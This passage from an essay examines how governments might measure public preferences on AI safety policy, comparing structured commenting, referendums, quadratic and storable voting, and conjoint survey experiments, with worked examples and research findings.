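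A more ambitious proposal, structured commenting, would use AI before people submit their comments. An assistant would ask the commenter which measure the comment concerns, what evidence supports it, who should act and what the person would accept in return. A vague letter asking AI companies to be careful might become a request that a named regulator require outside tests and block the release of systems that fail. Officials would get comments they could compare, and people without policy training would get some of the help lobbyists already have.

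The assistant may force people's concerns into categories chosen beforehand. One of ISED's eight themes was "Accelerating AI adoption across industry and governments". The view that Canada should adopt less AI has no obvious place there, and a sorting system could easily record it as a "barrier" to adoption, since one of the questions was about barriers. In ISED's account of the public's answers, the sections on safety and security cover bias, privacy, jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, but not loss of control over advanced systems. Perhaps hardly anyone raised it, or the system filed those answers under cybersecurity. Only a search of the original answers could show which.

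Structured commenting would make such errors harder to find if it kept only the categorised version of each comment. A safer design would store each commenter's own words, show the commenter the chosen category and let them correct it. It would also publish the number of comments that fitted no category, because a large number would be a sign that the organisers had asked the wrong questions. Better sorting would still not make the commenters more representative of the public.

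### Three majorities and one budget

A referendum gives every eligible voter the same say, so it avoids the worst of the selection problem. But it works less well when several measures depend on one another. In the invented example from the first section, independent testing (A), licensing (B) and emergency shutdown capacity (C) cost 40 units each, and the government has 80. Suppose the government puts each measure to a separate yes-or-no vote, and people vote yes on the two they want.

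| Equal groups of citizens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want A and B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Want A and C | Yes | No | Yes |
| Want B and C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2 to 1 | Passes 2 to 1 | Passes 2 to 1 |

All three measures pass, at a total cost of 120 units. No group voted for that package, and the government can't pay for it. Officials must then decide whether to overspend, fund each measure at two thirds of its cost, or drop one, although the vote was supposed to settle that choice.

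Separate votes work best when preferences are separable, meaning that a person's view on one measure does not depend on what happens to the others. Many views on AI do depend on other measures. Someone might support licensing only if independent testing also passes, reasoning that a regulator without test results has no sound basis for granting a licence. A yes-or-no ballot has no way to record that condition, so this voter has to guess whether testing will pass. A fixed budget creates the same dependence between otherwise unrelated measures. A person may want shutdown capacity, but not at the expense of testing.

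Yes-or-no votes can produce the outcome that every citizen ranks last. Suppose the government would find the missing 40 units by closing hospital wards, and every citizen considers this the worst possible outcome. Each group still votes for its two favourite measures, and the combined result is that the wards close.

Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker analysed this kind of result in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (1998). They showed that when people vote on several propositions separately, the winning combination can be the one the fewest voters chose, and may even be one that nobody chose. The paradox can also cause every measure to fail when every voter wants at least one. For example, suppose thirteen citizens vote on measures A, B and C. One wants all three, three want a different pair each, and nine want a single measure, with three behind each one. Each measure then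 gets six votes in favour and seven against, so all three fail.

Their real example comes from California, where voters faced 28 propositions in November 1990. None of the about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County voted for the winning side on all 28. A perfect match would have been unlikely even if the results had suited most people rather well, because 28 yes-or-no questions allow more than 268 million combinations. A package that matches nobody's votes exactly is also not always a bad one. In the example above, passing all three measures would be quite defensible if money were unlimited and the measures were independent, because two thirds of the citizens would object to removing any one of them. The paradox matters most where measures compete for the same money, staff or time, as safeguards for frontier AI often do.

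### Ballots with more than two options

Campaigners have begun to propose ballot measures on AI. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, agreed to merge their rival Californian initiatives on children's use of AI. Their joint proposal covered age checks, parental controls, limits on advertising to children and independent safety audits. Such an initiative goes before voters only if its backers collect enough signatures, and they can withdraw it in favour of a bill in the legislature.

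The proposal shows how much depends on the drafting. Bundling avoids the paradox because the drafters have already decided which measures belong together, but a voter who wants safety audits and dislikes age checks has to accept or reject both. Before the merger, Californians might have been able to choose between two versions, one from a company the law would regulate and one from a group that wanted the company regulated. The agreement left them a single text. A vote on a law about children and chatbots would also reveal little about what people would give up to reduce the risks from frontier AI.

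Referendums still have advantages over open comment. A ballot measure is usually a finished legal text, so it names an action and the body that must carry it out. A binding vote also takes away the government's freedom to interpret the result. Aaronson and Moreno use a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to consulting them to empowering them. At the empowering end, the promise to the public is "We will implement what you decide." Canada's ministers could describe 11,000 submissions as support for their own approach, but they would find it much harder to do that with a binding vote against them.

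These advantages matter most when a question can be decided separately from others. Voters could decide whether a government agency should have the power to block the release of a dangerous model, and a clear majority would settle it. Yes-or-no votes are less suited to setting amounts. If 60% of voters approved a 60-day wait before release, the result wouldn't show whether they would also have approved 90 days or would have preferred 30. Ballots are also slow. Californian initiatives go to voters at general elections, every two years, whereas Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model concerned a matter of weeks. A referendum could set lasting rules or create a regulator, but it couldn't decide individual releases.

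Some countries put more than two options on the ballot. Swiss voters may approve both a popular initiative and the government's counter-proposal, and they also choose which should take effect if both pass. New Zealand held a two-part vote on its electoral system in 1992. Voters first decided whether they wanted to change the system and then, whatever their answer, chose among four alternatives. In a two-part ballot on AI, voters could decide whether the government should spend 80 units on safety, and then which pair of measures it should buy.

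Brams and his colleagues suggested letting people vote on whole combinations, for instance by ranking them. The ballot in the example would list the three affordable pairs. If people could mark only their favourite, the three pairs would tie, but ranking can narrow the choice. Suppose, as in the first section, that both groups who want C would rather lose their other measure than lose C, while the group that wants A and B has no strong feelings and splits its second choices evenly. Each group has 100 citizens, and a pair gets two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. A and B together score 200 points, while A with C and B with C score 350 each. Both leading pairs include C, shutdown capacity, so only the choice between A and B remains open.

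The method becomes impractical as the list of measures grows. The eleven safeguards in the AI Policy Institute's June poll would make 2,048 possible packages, too many for any voter to rank. Someone would have to draw up a shortlist, and that person could shape the result by leaving out a popular combination. Quadratic voting avoids the need for a shortlist by giving each person a fixed number of credits to spread over the separate measures.

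## Linking issues through a shared budget of votes

Quadratic voting is a form of linking, which means deciding several issues together so that an answer on one limits or changes the answers on others. Linking is meant to discourage exaggeration. Suppose a government asks citizens how much they care about emergency shutdown capacity and promises to give more weight to those who care a lot. Everyone who wants it has a reason to answer "a great deal", so the government learns little more than it would from a yes-or-no vote. If the government instead asks about shutdown capacity and licensing together, and lets each citizen mark only one as important, a citizen who exaggerates about licensing gives up the mark for shutdown capacity. Citizens then do best by marking the measure they care about more.

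### The linking result

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their simplest example, two people choose between options a and b. Each person values b over a at −2, −1, 1 or 2, where a negative number means a preference for a. The four values are equally likely, and neither person knows the other's. When they disagree, the vote is tied and a coin toss settles it, even if one of them cares twice as much as the other. Such unequal disagreements make up a quarter of all cases, and the person who cares less wins half of them. Asking how strongly each person feels would not help, because both would claim to feel strongly.

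Now suppose the same two people face 100 decisions of this kind, and each has to announce each of the four values exactly 25 times. The organiser then makes every decision as if the announcements were true. Someone who values winning one decision at 2 and another at 1 has no reason to swap the two announcements, because she would then be more likely to win the decision that matters less to her and to lose the one that matters more.

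She may still have to misstate a few preferences. If she cares strongly about 60 of the 100 decisions, she must understate her feelings on ten of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein calculate that the share of forced misstatements is of the order of 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions roughly halves it. As K grows, the results approach those an organiser would choose if he knew everyone's true preferences. This holds for any efficient target rule, meaning one where no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel later loosened one bound in the paper's definition of approximate truthfulness and confirmed that the theorem holds, in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”* (2022).

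The theorem requires strong assumptions. The decisions must be independent copies of a single problem, so that a person's view on one does not help predict her view on another. Her overall satisfaction must be the sum of her satisfaction with each decision. The organiser must know how common each strength of preference is. Learning what other people know must not change what anyone wants.

AI safety measures fit these assumptions badly. A government might have only three or ten measures to decide on, and they are not copies of one another. A citizen who fears losing control of AI systems will probably feel strongly about both testing and shutdown capacity. She might also change her mind about licensing if she heard that security engineers strongly supported it. The theorem therefore can't guarantee truthful answers about AI policy. But the simpler idea behind it applies even with two decisions.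 People who would exaggerate when asked about each measure separately can have good reason to be honest about which of the two matters more to them.

### Storable votes

Jackson and Sonnenschein say that Alessandra Casella's storable votes prompted their own work. Under her system, each voter gets a stock of votes for a series of decisions and may cast several of them on one decision. The organiser doesn't have to know anything about people's preferences beforehand.

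Calculating the best way to use the votes is hard, because it depends on what everyone else does. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, found that laboratory subjects did not use the theoretically best strategy. But they did cast more votes on the decisions they cared about more, and the results were almost as efficient as the theory predicted. An easier version for large electorates gives each person one ordinary vote on every issue and a single bonus vote to add wherever they like. The bonus vote shows a person's top priority, but not how far it is ahead of the others.

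### How quadratic voting works

In quadratic voting, each person gets a fixed number of credits. Casting v votes on an issue uses v² credits, so each additional vote on that issue uses more credits than the one before.

| Votes on one issue | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 |
| 8 | 64 | 15 |
| 9 | 81 | 17 |
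| 10 | 100 | 19 |

*Voting Squared: Quadratic Voting in Democratic Politics* (2015) proposed the method as a remedy for the tyranny of the majority, where many people with weak preferences outvote a few with strong ones. In *Quadratic Voting*, RadicalxChange, a group that promotes the method, compares the credits to a fixed amount of "voice", so people who shout about one issue have less left for the rest.

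Because each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, people's votes should be proportional to how much they care about each issue. Suppose a voter values winning issue i at uᵢ and believes that one more vote has the same small chance p of changing the result on any issue. An extra vote on issue i is then worth p × uᵢ to her. If she has already cast vᵢ votes on it, the extra vote takes about 2vᵢ credits. She does best by moving credits to the issues where they add the most value, until p × uᵢ / 2vᵢ is the same for every issue. This makes vᵢ proportional to uᵢ, so an issue that matters twice as much to her gets twice as many votes.

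If each vote took one credit, no matter how many she had already cast on an issue, she would do best to put all her credits on her most important issue. Her answers would then reveal nothing about her second and third priorities.

The assumption about p matters a great deal because a voter who feels sure that independent testing will pass has a reason to save her credits for a closer contest, however much she wants testing. Safeguards as popular as the off switch could then receive few votes because everyone expected them to win.

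### Three groups with 100 credits each

In the invented example, independent testing (A), licensing (B) and emergency shutdown capacity (C) tied in yes-or-no votes, but the government can afford only two of them. The table shows the votes that one citizen from each of the three groups casts when every citizen gets 100 credits.

| | A | B | C | Credits used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 100 |
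| Group 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 97 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 97 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 18 | |

The government funds C and A. The result for C is secure. Even if group 1 could vote against measures and cast 8 votes against C and 4 each for A and B, C would still lead with 10 votes to 8 each for A and B. The choice of A over B is much less secure, since it depends on group 1's mild preference for testing. If group 1 had cast 7 votes each for A and B, the two would have tied at 11.

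Giving each citizen one bonus vote would have picked the same pair. If each votes for their two measures and adds the bonus to their favourite, C gets 4 votes, A gets 3 and B gets 2. An organiser who only wants to know which two measures to fund may not need the quadratic formula.

Quadratic voting also doesn't keep the government within its budget, because credits limit how strongly people can support measures rather than which measures they can choose. In its usual form, each proposal passes if the votes for it outnumber the votes against. All three measures would pass under that rule, again at a cost of 120 units. Spending stays at 80 units here because the government funds only the two measures with the most votes.

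The totals also can't show how much group 1 cares compared with the others. Its citizens may not feel strongly about testing or licensing, but each still has 100 credits to spend. Their 8 votes for A show that they prefer testing to licensing by about four to three, but it is impossible to tell whether those votes reflect more concern than group 2's 4 votes for A.

### Tests against rating scales

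*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) tested whether these votes reveal anything that ordinary surveys miss. The researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to one of three surveys about the same ten policy issues. The first used rating scales, on which people said whether they favoured or opposed each policy and how strongly. The second added a question about how important each issue was to them personally. The third gave people 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies, at quadratic prices.

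The respondents could then act on their views, for instance by donating to a group that campaigns for gun control or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. This let the researchers check which survey best identified the people who cared enough to do something. Rating scales did reasonably well, the question about importance improved on them somewhat, and quadratic voting gave the most consistent improvement. Quadratic voting was particularly good at separating people who would all have ticked the strongest answer on a rating scale, some of whom care intensely while others are repeating their party's position.

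Quadratic votes also distinguished between people who stood to benefit from a policy and people it would not affect, which rating scales did only weakly. This is the best evidence that a shared budget measures preference intensity. But it comes from issues such as gun control, which Americans have had decades to think about, and few of them have had to form an opinion on licensing large training runs.

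Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, examined whether such votes would lead to better decisions. In 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions then being prepared for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Participants first voted yes or no on each proposition and divided 100 points among the four by importance. Half the sample then cast a bonus vote. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, choosing between four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 and one of weight 2.

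Neither method changed the result on any of the four propositions. To see what might happen in similar electorates, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from each half of their respondents. The minority won at least one proposition in 30% of the samples with quadratic voting and 35% of those with bonus votes. The researchers then used the importance points to measure each method's gain over deciding at random. Quadratic voting achieved 98% of the possible gain and majority voting 94%. In the other half of the sample, bonus votes achieved 85% and majority voting 71%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

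People's actual choices also departed from the theory. About 40% took the single heaviest vote, compared with the 24% implied by their own importance points. When the simulations used these choices, results got worse overall in 36% of the quadratic samples in which a minority won something. Quadratic voting can therefore help a minority with intense preferences, but it sometimes helps one whose preferences are less intense than its votes suggest.

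*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, by Bassetti, Chen and Dias, describes a small pilot of the comparison in local government in Brisbane, Australia. The researchers used an online voting portal with about 500 active users in the Gabba Ward. They randomly assigned suburbs to a quadratic or a rating-scale survey on ten local policy issues and sent councillors the results. The sample report for quadratic voting showed each citizen as a bubble, with larger bubbles for stronger views. The researchers expected to observe the votes of 26 councillors and predicted that those who received quadratic results would follow public opinion more closely.

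They found no detectable difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, a policy that citizens rated 0.1 higher got about 0.074 more support from councillors who had seen quadratic results and 0.071 more from those who had seen rating scales. The pilot was small and could have missed a modest effect. It also had no control group of councillors who saw no survey results, so the councillors may have already agreed with their constituents or voted with their parties. If so, better information about the intensity of citizens' preferences would have been of little use to them.

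### The Inclusive.AI experiments

Researchers have also tried quadratic voting on questions about AI. In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues built a platform where people discuss how an AI system should behave, first with a chatbot and then with each other, before they vote. Its voting methods come from decentralised autonomous organisations, online groups whose members vote with digital tokens.

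Their experiment had 183 participants, including people with visual impairments. Half were in the United States and half in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. They discussed stereotypes in AI-generated images, starting with an image generated from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". Participants could vote to keep the model as it was, to use more information about the user, to track and apply users' preferences, or to add tags to requests. The researchers randomly varied the voting rule (quadratic or ranked) and the distribution of tokens. Either everyone had the same number, or 20% of participants held 80% of the tokens, as early adopters of a technology might.

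In the unequal version, each early adopter has 16 times as many tokens as anyone else. If each token counts as one vote and each person backs only one option, the early adopters control 80% of the vote. Quadratic voting gives each of them only four times as many votes as an ordinary participant, because the square root of 16 is 4. This reduces their combined share of the vote to half, which is still more than their share of the participants.

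The observed effects were less clear. In results for 102 of the participants, the option of using more information about the user received about 11 percentage points less of people's tokens under quadratic voting. That difference was statistically significant in the simplest analysis (p = 0.022), but not once the researchers allowed the effect of the voting rule to depend on how they had distributed the tokens (p = 0.107). The distribution itself made no detectable difference. The paper reports that different voting arrangements produced different winners, yet the average participant gave the largest share of tokens, between 30% and 34%, to tracking users' preferences in all four groups. (Both can be true, since a few people with most of the tokens can outvote the average participant.)

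People rated quadratic voting about 0.4 points fairer than ranked voting on a five-point scale, but slightly lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. The researchers compared more than twenty ratings, so a few of the differences probably arose by chance.

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues repeated the design with 114 American users of generative AI. This time they asked how a model should summarise political videos, using a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate as the example. Participants used either quadratic voting or weighted voting, in which each token counts in full. The two most popular options were for the model to give more specific facts and to analyse the speakers' emotions.

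| Voting rule and distribution of tokens | Average share for more facts | Average share for emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 43% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 33% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal | 39% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 40% | 24% |

The option "More facts" came first every time. Unequal tokens narrowed its lead under quadratic voting and widened it under weighted voting, but each group had only 27 to 30 people, so these changes are little evidence of a real effect. According to the paper's abstract, voting methods significantly influenced outcomes, but the significant effects the paper reports for them are on how people felt about the process. For example, participants were less worried about unexpected results under quadratic voting, and equal tokens raised their ratings of political equality by 0.8 points out of five.

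Both experiments show that ordinary users can take part in a quadratic vote about AI and mostly like it. They provide much less evidence about linking issues, because participants chose among four answers to one question and didn't have to give up influence over image stereotypes to gain influence over another issue, such as model security.

### Collusion and difficulty

Because each extra vote for a measure costs more than the last, citizens have a reason to trade votes. Suppose one citizen cares only about testing and another only about shutdown capacity. If they act separately, each spends 100 credits on 10 votes for one measure. If they agree to cast 7 votes each for each measure, each spends 98 credits and both measures get 14 votes. An organised group can therefore gain more influence than the same number of unconnected people. Inclusive.AI acknowledges that a black market in votes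 would be hard to suppress.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's method resists collusion by replacing a group's announcements with random ones when they depart too far from the expected pattern, which few governments could accept. A better defence for a public consultation is to choose participants at random and keep their answers secret. Strangers in a national survey can't easily find each other to strike a bargain, and they couldn't check whether a partner had kept it. In an open online vote, groups like those that circulated templates for the British copyright consultation could just as easily tell their supporters how to spend their credits.

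Quadratic voting is also harder than ticking a box. Cavaillé and colleagues warn that some people may find it too demanding and fall back on crude rules of thumb, and that a tight budget may lead others to take votes away from issues more or less at random. Software can do the arithmetic, show the remaining credits and let people revise their choices, but people still have to work out what they care about.

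Evidence from a simpler method is mixed. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) compared ranked ballots with cumulative voting, in which people divide a fixed number of points among projects, with every point counting equally. Cumulative voting was preferred by 75% of respondents and ranking by 19%. But when asked about voting methods in general, people leaned towards a simple method over a more accurate but complex one. The participants in the image experiment don't offer much reassurance either, since 73% of them had at least a bachelor's degree and about half used an AI assistant almost every day. Before relying on quadratic votes about AI, a government should at least ask some respondents to repeat the exercise and check whether their priorities stay the same.

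### Who writes the list, and what belongs on it

Whoever writes the list of issues can change the result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the organisers of the invented vote split shutdown capacity into two items, one for staff and equipment and another for legal authority. Citizens in groups 2 and 3 might cast 6 votes for each item, which would use 88 credits together with their 4 votes for A or B. Each shutdown item would then get 12 votes, the same as testing, whereas the undivided measure beat testing by 18 to 12. Adding a popular but unrelated issue, such as child safety, would draw credits away from all the measures on frontier AI.

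Casella and Sanchez accept that their respondents' points measure the strength of preferences only relative to the four propositions on the list. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting citizens propose items, as the Inclusive.AI researchers did when they drew up voting options from participants' discussions. Organisers can also give random halves of a sample different versions of the list. If shutdown capacity ranked first on one version and fourth on the other, officials would know not to rely on either ranking.

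Some issues are too unequal in importance to share a budget. A citizen might think that preventing human extinction matters a thousand times more than labelling AI-generated content. With 100 credits and whole votes, she can favour preventing extinction by at most 9 votes to 1 if she also votes for labels. Her neighbour, who considers the extinction risk imaginary, can cast 10 votes for labels. The two then have about the same influence, even if the first citizen is right about the stakes.

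Defenders can reply that equal influence is intended. If people could gain votes by claiming enormous stakes, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate, which linking was supposed to prevent. That is a good argument for equal budgets, but it doesn't make extinction and content labels comparable. Votes on extinction also mix people's values with their beliefs about how likely it is. A more useful list would include measures of similar scope and state what each is expected to achieve. Organisers could use separate budgets for frontier risks and consumer protection, but they would then have to decide themselves how much attention each subject deserves.

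Like yes-or-no ballots, quadratic voting has people vote on each measure separately, which is a weakness even when the list is well chosen. A citizen who wants licensing only if it comes with independent testing may cast the same votes as someone who wants licensing in any case. To tell the two apart, a survey has to show people whole packages of measures.

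## Choosing between policy packages in survey experiments

A conjoint experiment is a survey in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. If the features include amounts, such as months of delay, researchers can use the choices to estimate how large a trade-off people would accept.

### How random packages isolate a feature

Suppose a government wants to know what citizens think of three features of a policy on frontier AI. The policy either requires a licence for large training runs or doesn't, assigns the testing of new models to a public agency or a private firm, and makes companies wait one month or six before release. These options combine into eight packages. The survey software draws two at random, the respondent picks the one she prefers, and she then sees a new pair.

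In ordinary politics, the party that proposes licences may also propose long waits, so support for its bill does not show which part people like. In the experiment, packages with a licence have long waits as often as short ones, and public testers as often as private ones. If people choose packages with a licence more often, the licence must be the reason.

Researchers often summarise the choices with a marginal mean, which is the share of packages with a given feature that people chose. If 10,000 of the packages shown included a licence and people chose 5,600 of them, the marginal mean is 56%. A feature that had no effect would have a marginal mean of 50%, because people choose one package from each pair. If packages without a licence appeared equally often, their marginal mean is 44%, so the licence raised the share chosen by 12 percentage points.

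A marginal mean averages over every combination of the other features, but researchers can also compare the combinations. Suppose licensing raises a package's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points when a public agency does the testing and by 4 points when a private firm does. Many people then want licensing mainly if it comes with public testing.

### From choices to months of delay

Economists usually call this kind of survey a discrete choice experiment and fit a model to the answers. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which used one to compare ethical principles for AI systems, explains the underlying theory of random utility. Each option has some value, or utility, to the respondent, and she picks the one with the most. Researchers can't observe these values, but they can infer from many choices how much each feature raises or lowers an option's value.

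Suppose the packages differ in the risk of an AI catastrophe and in how long they delay new models. An invented survey might give this result:

score = −0.40 × risk in percentage points − 0.10 × delay in months

Each extra percentage point of risk lowers a package's score by 0.40, and each extra month of delay lowers it by 0.10. In the most common version of the model (the logit), the chance that someone picks package 2 over package 1 is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is package 2's score minus package 1's. The table compares a package with a 3% risk and a two-month delay, which scores −1.4, with three packages that have a 2% risk.

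| Package with a 2% risk | Score | Share who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-month delay | −1.1 | 57% |
| 6-month delay | −1.4 | 50% |
| 12-month delay | −2.0 | 35% |

People are evenly split when the safer package takes four months longer. Dividing the risk coefficient by the delay coefficient gives the same answer, 0.40 / 0.10 = 4 months of delay for each point of risk removed. This exchange rate is the method's main attraction because regulators can use its units. It is also more robust than the separate coefficients. If half the respondents were distracted, both coefficients might shrink, say to −0.20 and −0.05, but the ratio would still be four.

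The rate holds only for the kinds of packages people saw. The formula implies that they would wait 40 months to remove ten points of risk, but a survey with delays of up to a year offers no evidence about that.

Gibbons (2025), in *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, registered a British experiment that gives error rates as numbers. Respondents imagine that their council is choosing a program to help social workers assess reports about children. They learn that social workers on their own miss 10 at-risk children in every 100 referred and needlessly investigate another 10. Each program reduces each type of error by 0 to 10 children. The programs also differ in how much the public can find out about them and in whether they make a preliminary decision or only a recommendation.

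Dividing the coefficient for public information by the coefficient for one fewer needless investigation would show how many extra needless investigations people would tolerate for a program they can understand. Gibbons planned to survey 2,211 adults and to repeat each person's first pair of packages in reverse order to test consistency. He also planned to use a mixed logit, a model that lets this trade-off vary from person to person.

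A similar experiment on frontier AI would have to show participants less reliable numbers. A council can count the children its staff missed, but there is no comparable record of past AI catastrophes, so the percentages would have to come from experts, who disagree widely.

### Seven countries and three features

In 2022, researchers used a conjoint experiment to ask people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China about restricting or banning AI systems. One dilemma was whether people would prefer a workplace system that creates jobs but shares workers' data without their consent, or one that asks for consent but replaces the workers. Economic and ethical features both strongly affected people's answers, and the way people balanced the two when considering a ban differed considerably between countries.

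In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed at least 2,000 adults in each of seven countries about proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features: its purpose (to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), who would develop it (government authorities or technology firms), and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents saw nine pairs of proposals and chose one from each pair. Three pairs concerned AI in the workplace, three AI in policing and three AI in warfare. A short text before each set of three described both benefits and risks.

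Safety mattered most. People chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 points. They also preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety over innovation, because both proposals had the same objective in about 43% of the pairs. The published averages imply that when the objectives differed, people picked safety about 61% of the time overall and about 65% of the time in the United States. The US majority is narrower than Gallup's 80% to 9% for keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Some of the difference comes from the design, because respondents had two other features to consider and those who weren't paying attention chose more or less at random.

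The countries differed widely. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and a minus sign means that people leaned the other way.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
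| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The preference for safety was not significant in China and narrowly missed significance in India, though the paper's main text names only China as an exception. Few Indians with little education answered the survey, so the weighting counted some respondents up to 17 times, which made the Indian estimate imprecise. Both results become significant without the weights. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two countries care more about the growth AI might bring.

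The last column may matter more for frontier AI, because an international limit on frontier models would most need the agreement of China and the United States. Five publics preferred international rules, but the Chinese public preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference.

The preference for safety hardly varied by subject, with gaps of 12 points for the workplace and policing and 14 points for warfare. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points. On workplace AI, people did not mind whether governments or firms wrote the rules.

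The most popular of the eight possible packages combined safety, government authority and international rules. Based on the regression results, it had about a 59% chance of being selected. The least popular, which combined innovation, company rules and national scope, had about a 41% chance. Lundgren and Tallberg liken the first to the EU's AI Act and the second to the current American approach.

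They also tested whether the features depended on one another and found little sign of it, though in one of two analyses safety gained slightly more support when governments were in charge. Asking about packages therefore added little to what separate questions might have shown about these features. Asking about packages is more useful for measures that do depend on each other, such as licensing and testing.

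### Labels without amounts

The features in this experiment are broad labels. Like the polls that mention slower innovation, they give no amounts, so "strengthening people's safety" could mean a warning notice or a five-year ban on new models. The safety gap is about four times as large as the other two, but a regulator can't use that ratio to work out whether people would accept 60 days of delay, or what they would expect in return.

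Of the three texts, the one on warfare mentioned weapons with little human oversight, and the other two covered jobs, privacy and biased policing. None described a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. A preference that held up across three such different uses probably extends to loss of control or engineered pandemics, but its strength there is unknown. The answers could be quite different if respondents were shown the costs of preventing such events.

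On Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-point rating scale, where the midpoint is 4, the least popular package would score about 4.5 and the most popular only about 4.8. The forced choices rank the packages more clearly. But respondents had to choose one proposal from every pair and couldn't choose no regulation, so the ranking doesn't show which packages they would accept.

It made sense to keep the experiment simple, because people can compare three features with two versions each, and a longer list would have encouraged them to ignore most of it. An experiment on frontier AI should replace the labels with amounts.

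Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians that did include amounts. Of the respondents, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. That is nearly 27 months of delay per percentage point of risk, compared with four in the invented example. A majority would support even a 50-year delay, or about 133 months per point.

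Unlike Lundgren and Tallberg's labels, these answers put a quantity on each side of the trade, but they are still less informative than choices between packages. As in other polls that state only a downside, people could accept a delay without giving up anything else. Many respondents would also die before a fifty-year delay ended, and majority support for it may mean that they put little value on advanced AI or weren't picturing what it might do for them. A conjoint experiment could separate these explanations by including medical advances or lower prices in the packages.

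### Whether choosing changes priorities

A survey that makes people face a trade-off may change what they want. *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (An and Zhu, 2026) is a registered trial designed to test this with AI systems that manage road traffic. Participants first rate the importance of efficiency, safety and privacy from 1 to 9. One group then chooses between systems that differ in all three, while a control group reads a neutral description. Everyone then rates the same goals again. If the group that made choices now cares less about privacy than the control group does, making the choices probably changed their priorities.

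The registry lists no results yet, and the trial is due to run until 31 December 2026. Of the 2,000 participants, 1,800 will make choices and only 200 will be in the control group, so a small change would be hard to detect.

Lundgren and Tallberg varied the order of the three subjects, and the preference for government over companies was about 4 points stronger in the second set of questions than in the first. Since it averaged only 2.9 points overall, it must have been close to zero when people started. The preference for safety didn't change detectably as people answered more questions. On this evidence, people already had a view about safety when they came to the survey, but worked out who should write the rules while answering.

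Someone who has never considered the question may need a few examples before she knows what she thinks, so a preference that appears halfway through a questionnaire is not necessarily a fault. But officials should trust such a preference less, and a short practice round before the real choices would be a sensible precaution.

### When the average and the majority disagree

Suppose 100 citizens choose between packages with two features, the objective (safety or innovation) and who writes the rules (government or companies). Forty of them put safety first and always choose it. The other 60 mainly want the government to write the rules. They mildly prefer innovation to safety, but only use that preference to break ties.

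Suppose 100 citizens choose between pairs of packages, one aimed at safety and the other at innovation. Forty always choose safety. The other 60 choose the package with government rules if only one has them, and otherwise choose innovation. In half the pairs, the same body writes the rules for both packages, so the 60 choose innovation. In the other half, the safety package has the government rules half the time, so the 60 choose safety in 25% of all pairs. The 100 citizens therefore choose safety 55% of the time on average, although 60 of them would choose innovation if the packages differed in nothing else.

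Lundgren and Tallberg's averages can't rule out something similar. With their three features, safety could get a 61% share if 37% of people always chose it and everyone else decided on the other two features first, with a mild preference for innovation. The small gaps on those other features don't rule this out, because supporters of government rules and supporters of company rules could cancel each other out.

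This case is extreme, and unlikely in the United States, where polls that ask directly about safety and innovation also find majorities for safety. Researchers can easily check using the pairs that differed only in the objective, which should be about one in seven pairs in the experiment, or some 18,000. If most people chose safety in those pairs, the majority and the average agree.

There is a good case for using the average even when it differs from the majority preference. In the example, a government that switched its package from innovation to safety would gain 40 firm supporters in every contest and lose the other 60 only when the packages were otherwise equal. The average reflects both which side people take and how much they care, which is useful to someone designing a whole package. But an official would be wrong to describe it as the share of citizens who want safety.

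Averages can also hide differences between groups. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller among highly educated, well-paid professionals and managers than among people with none of these characteristics. An exchange rate would probably vary in the same way, so researchers should report its distribution across the population as well as its average.

### Choices without consequences

Respondents in these surveys don't experience the consequences of the package they choose. For example, someone can choose a long delay for AI without having to wait longer for the medicines it would hold up.

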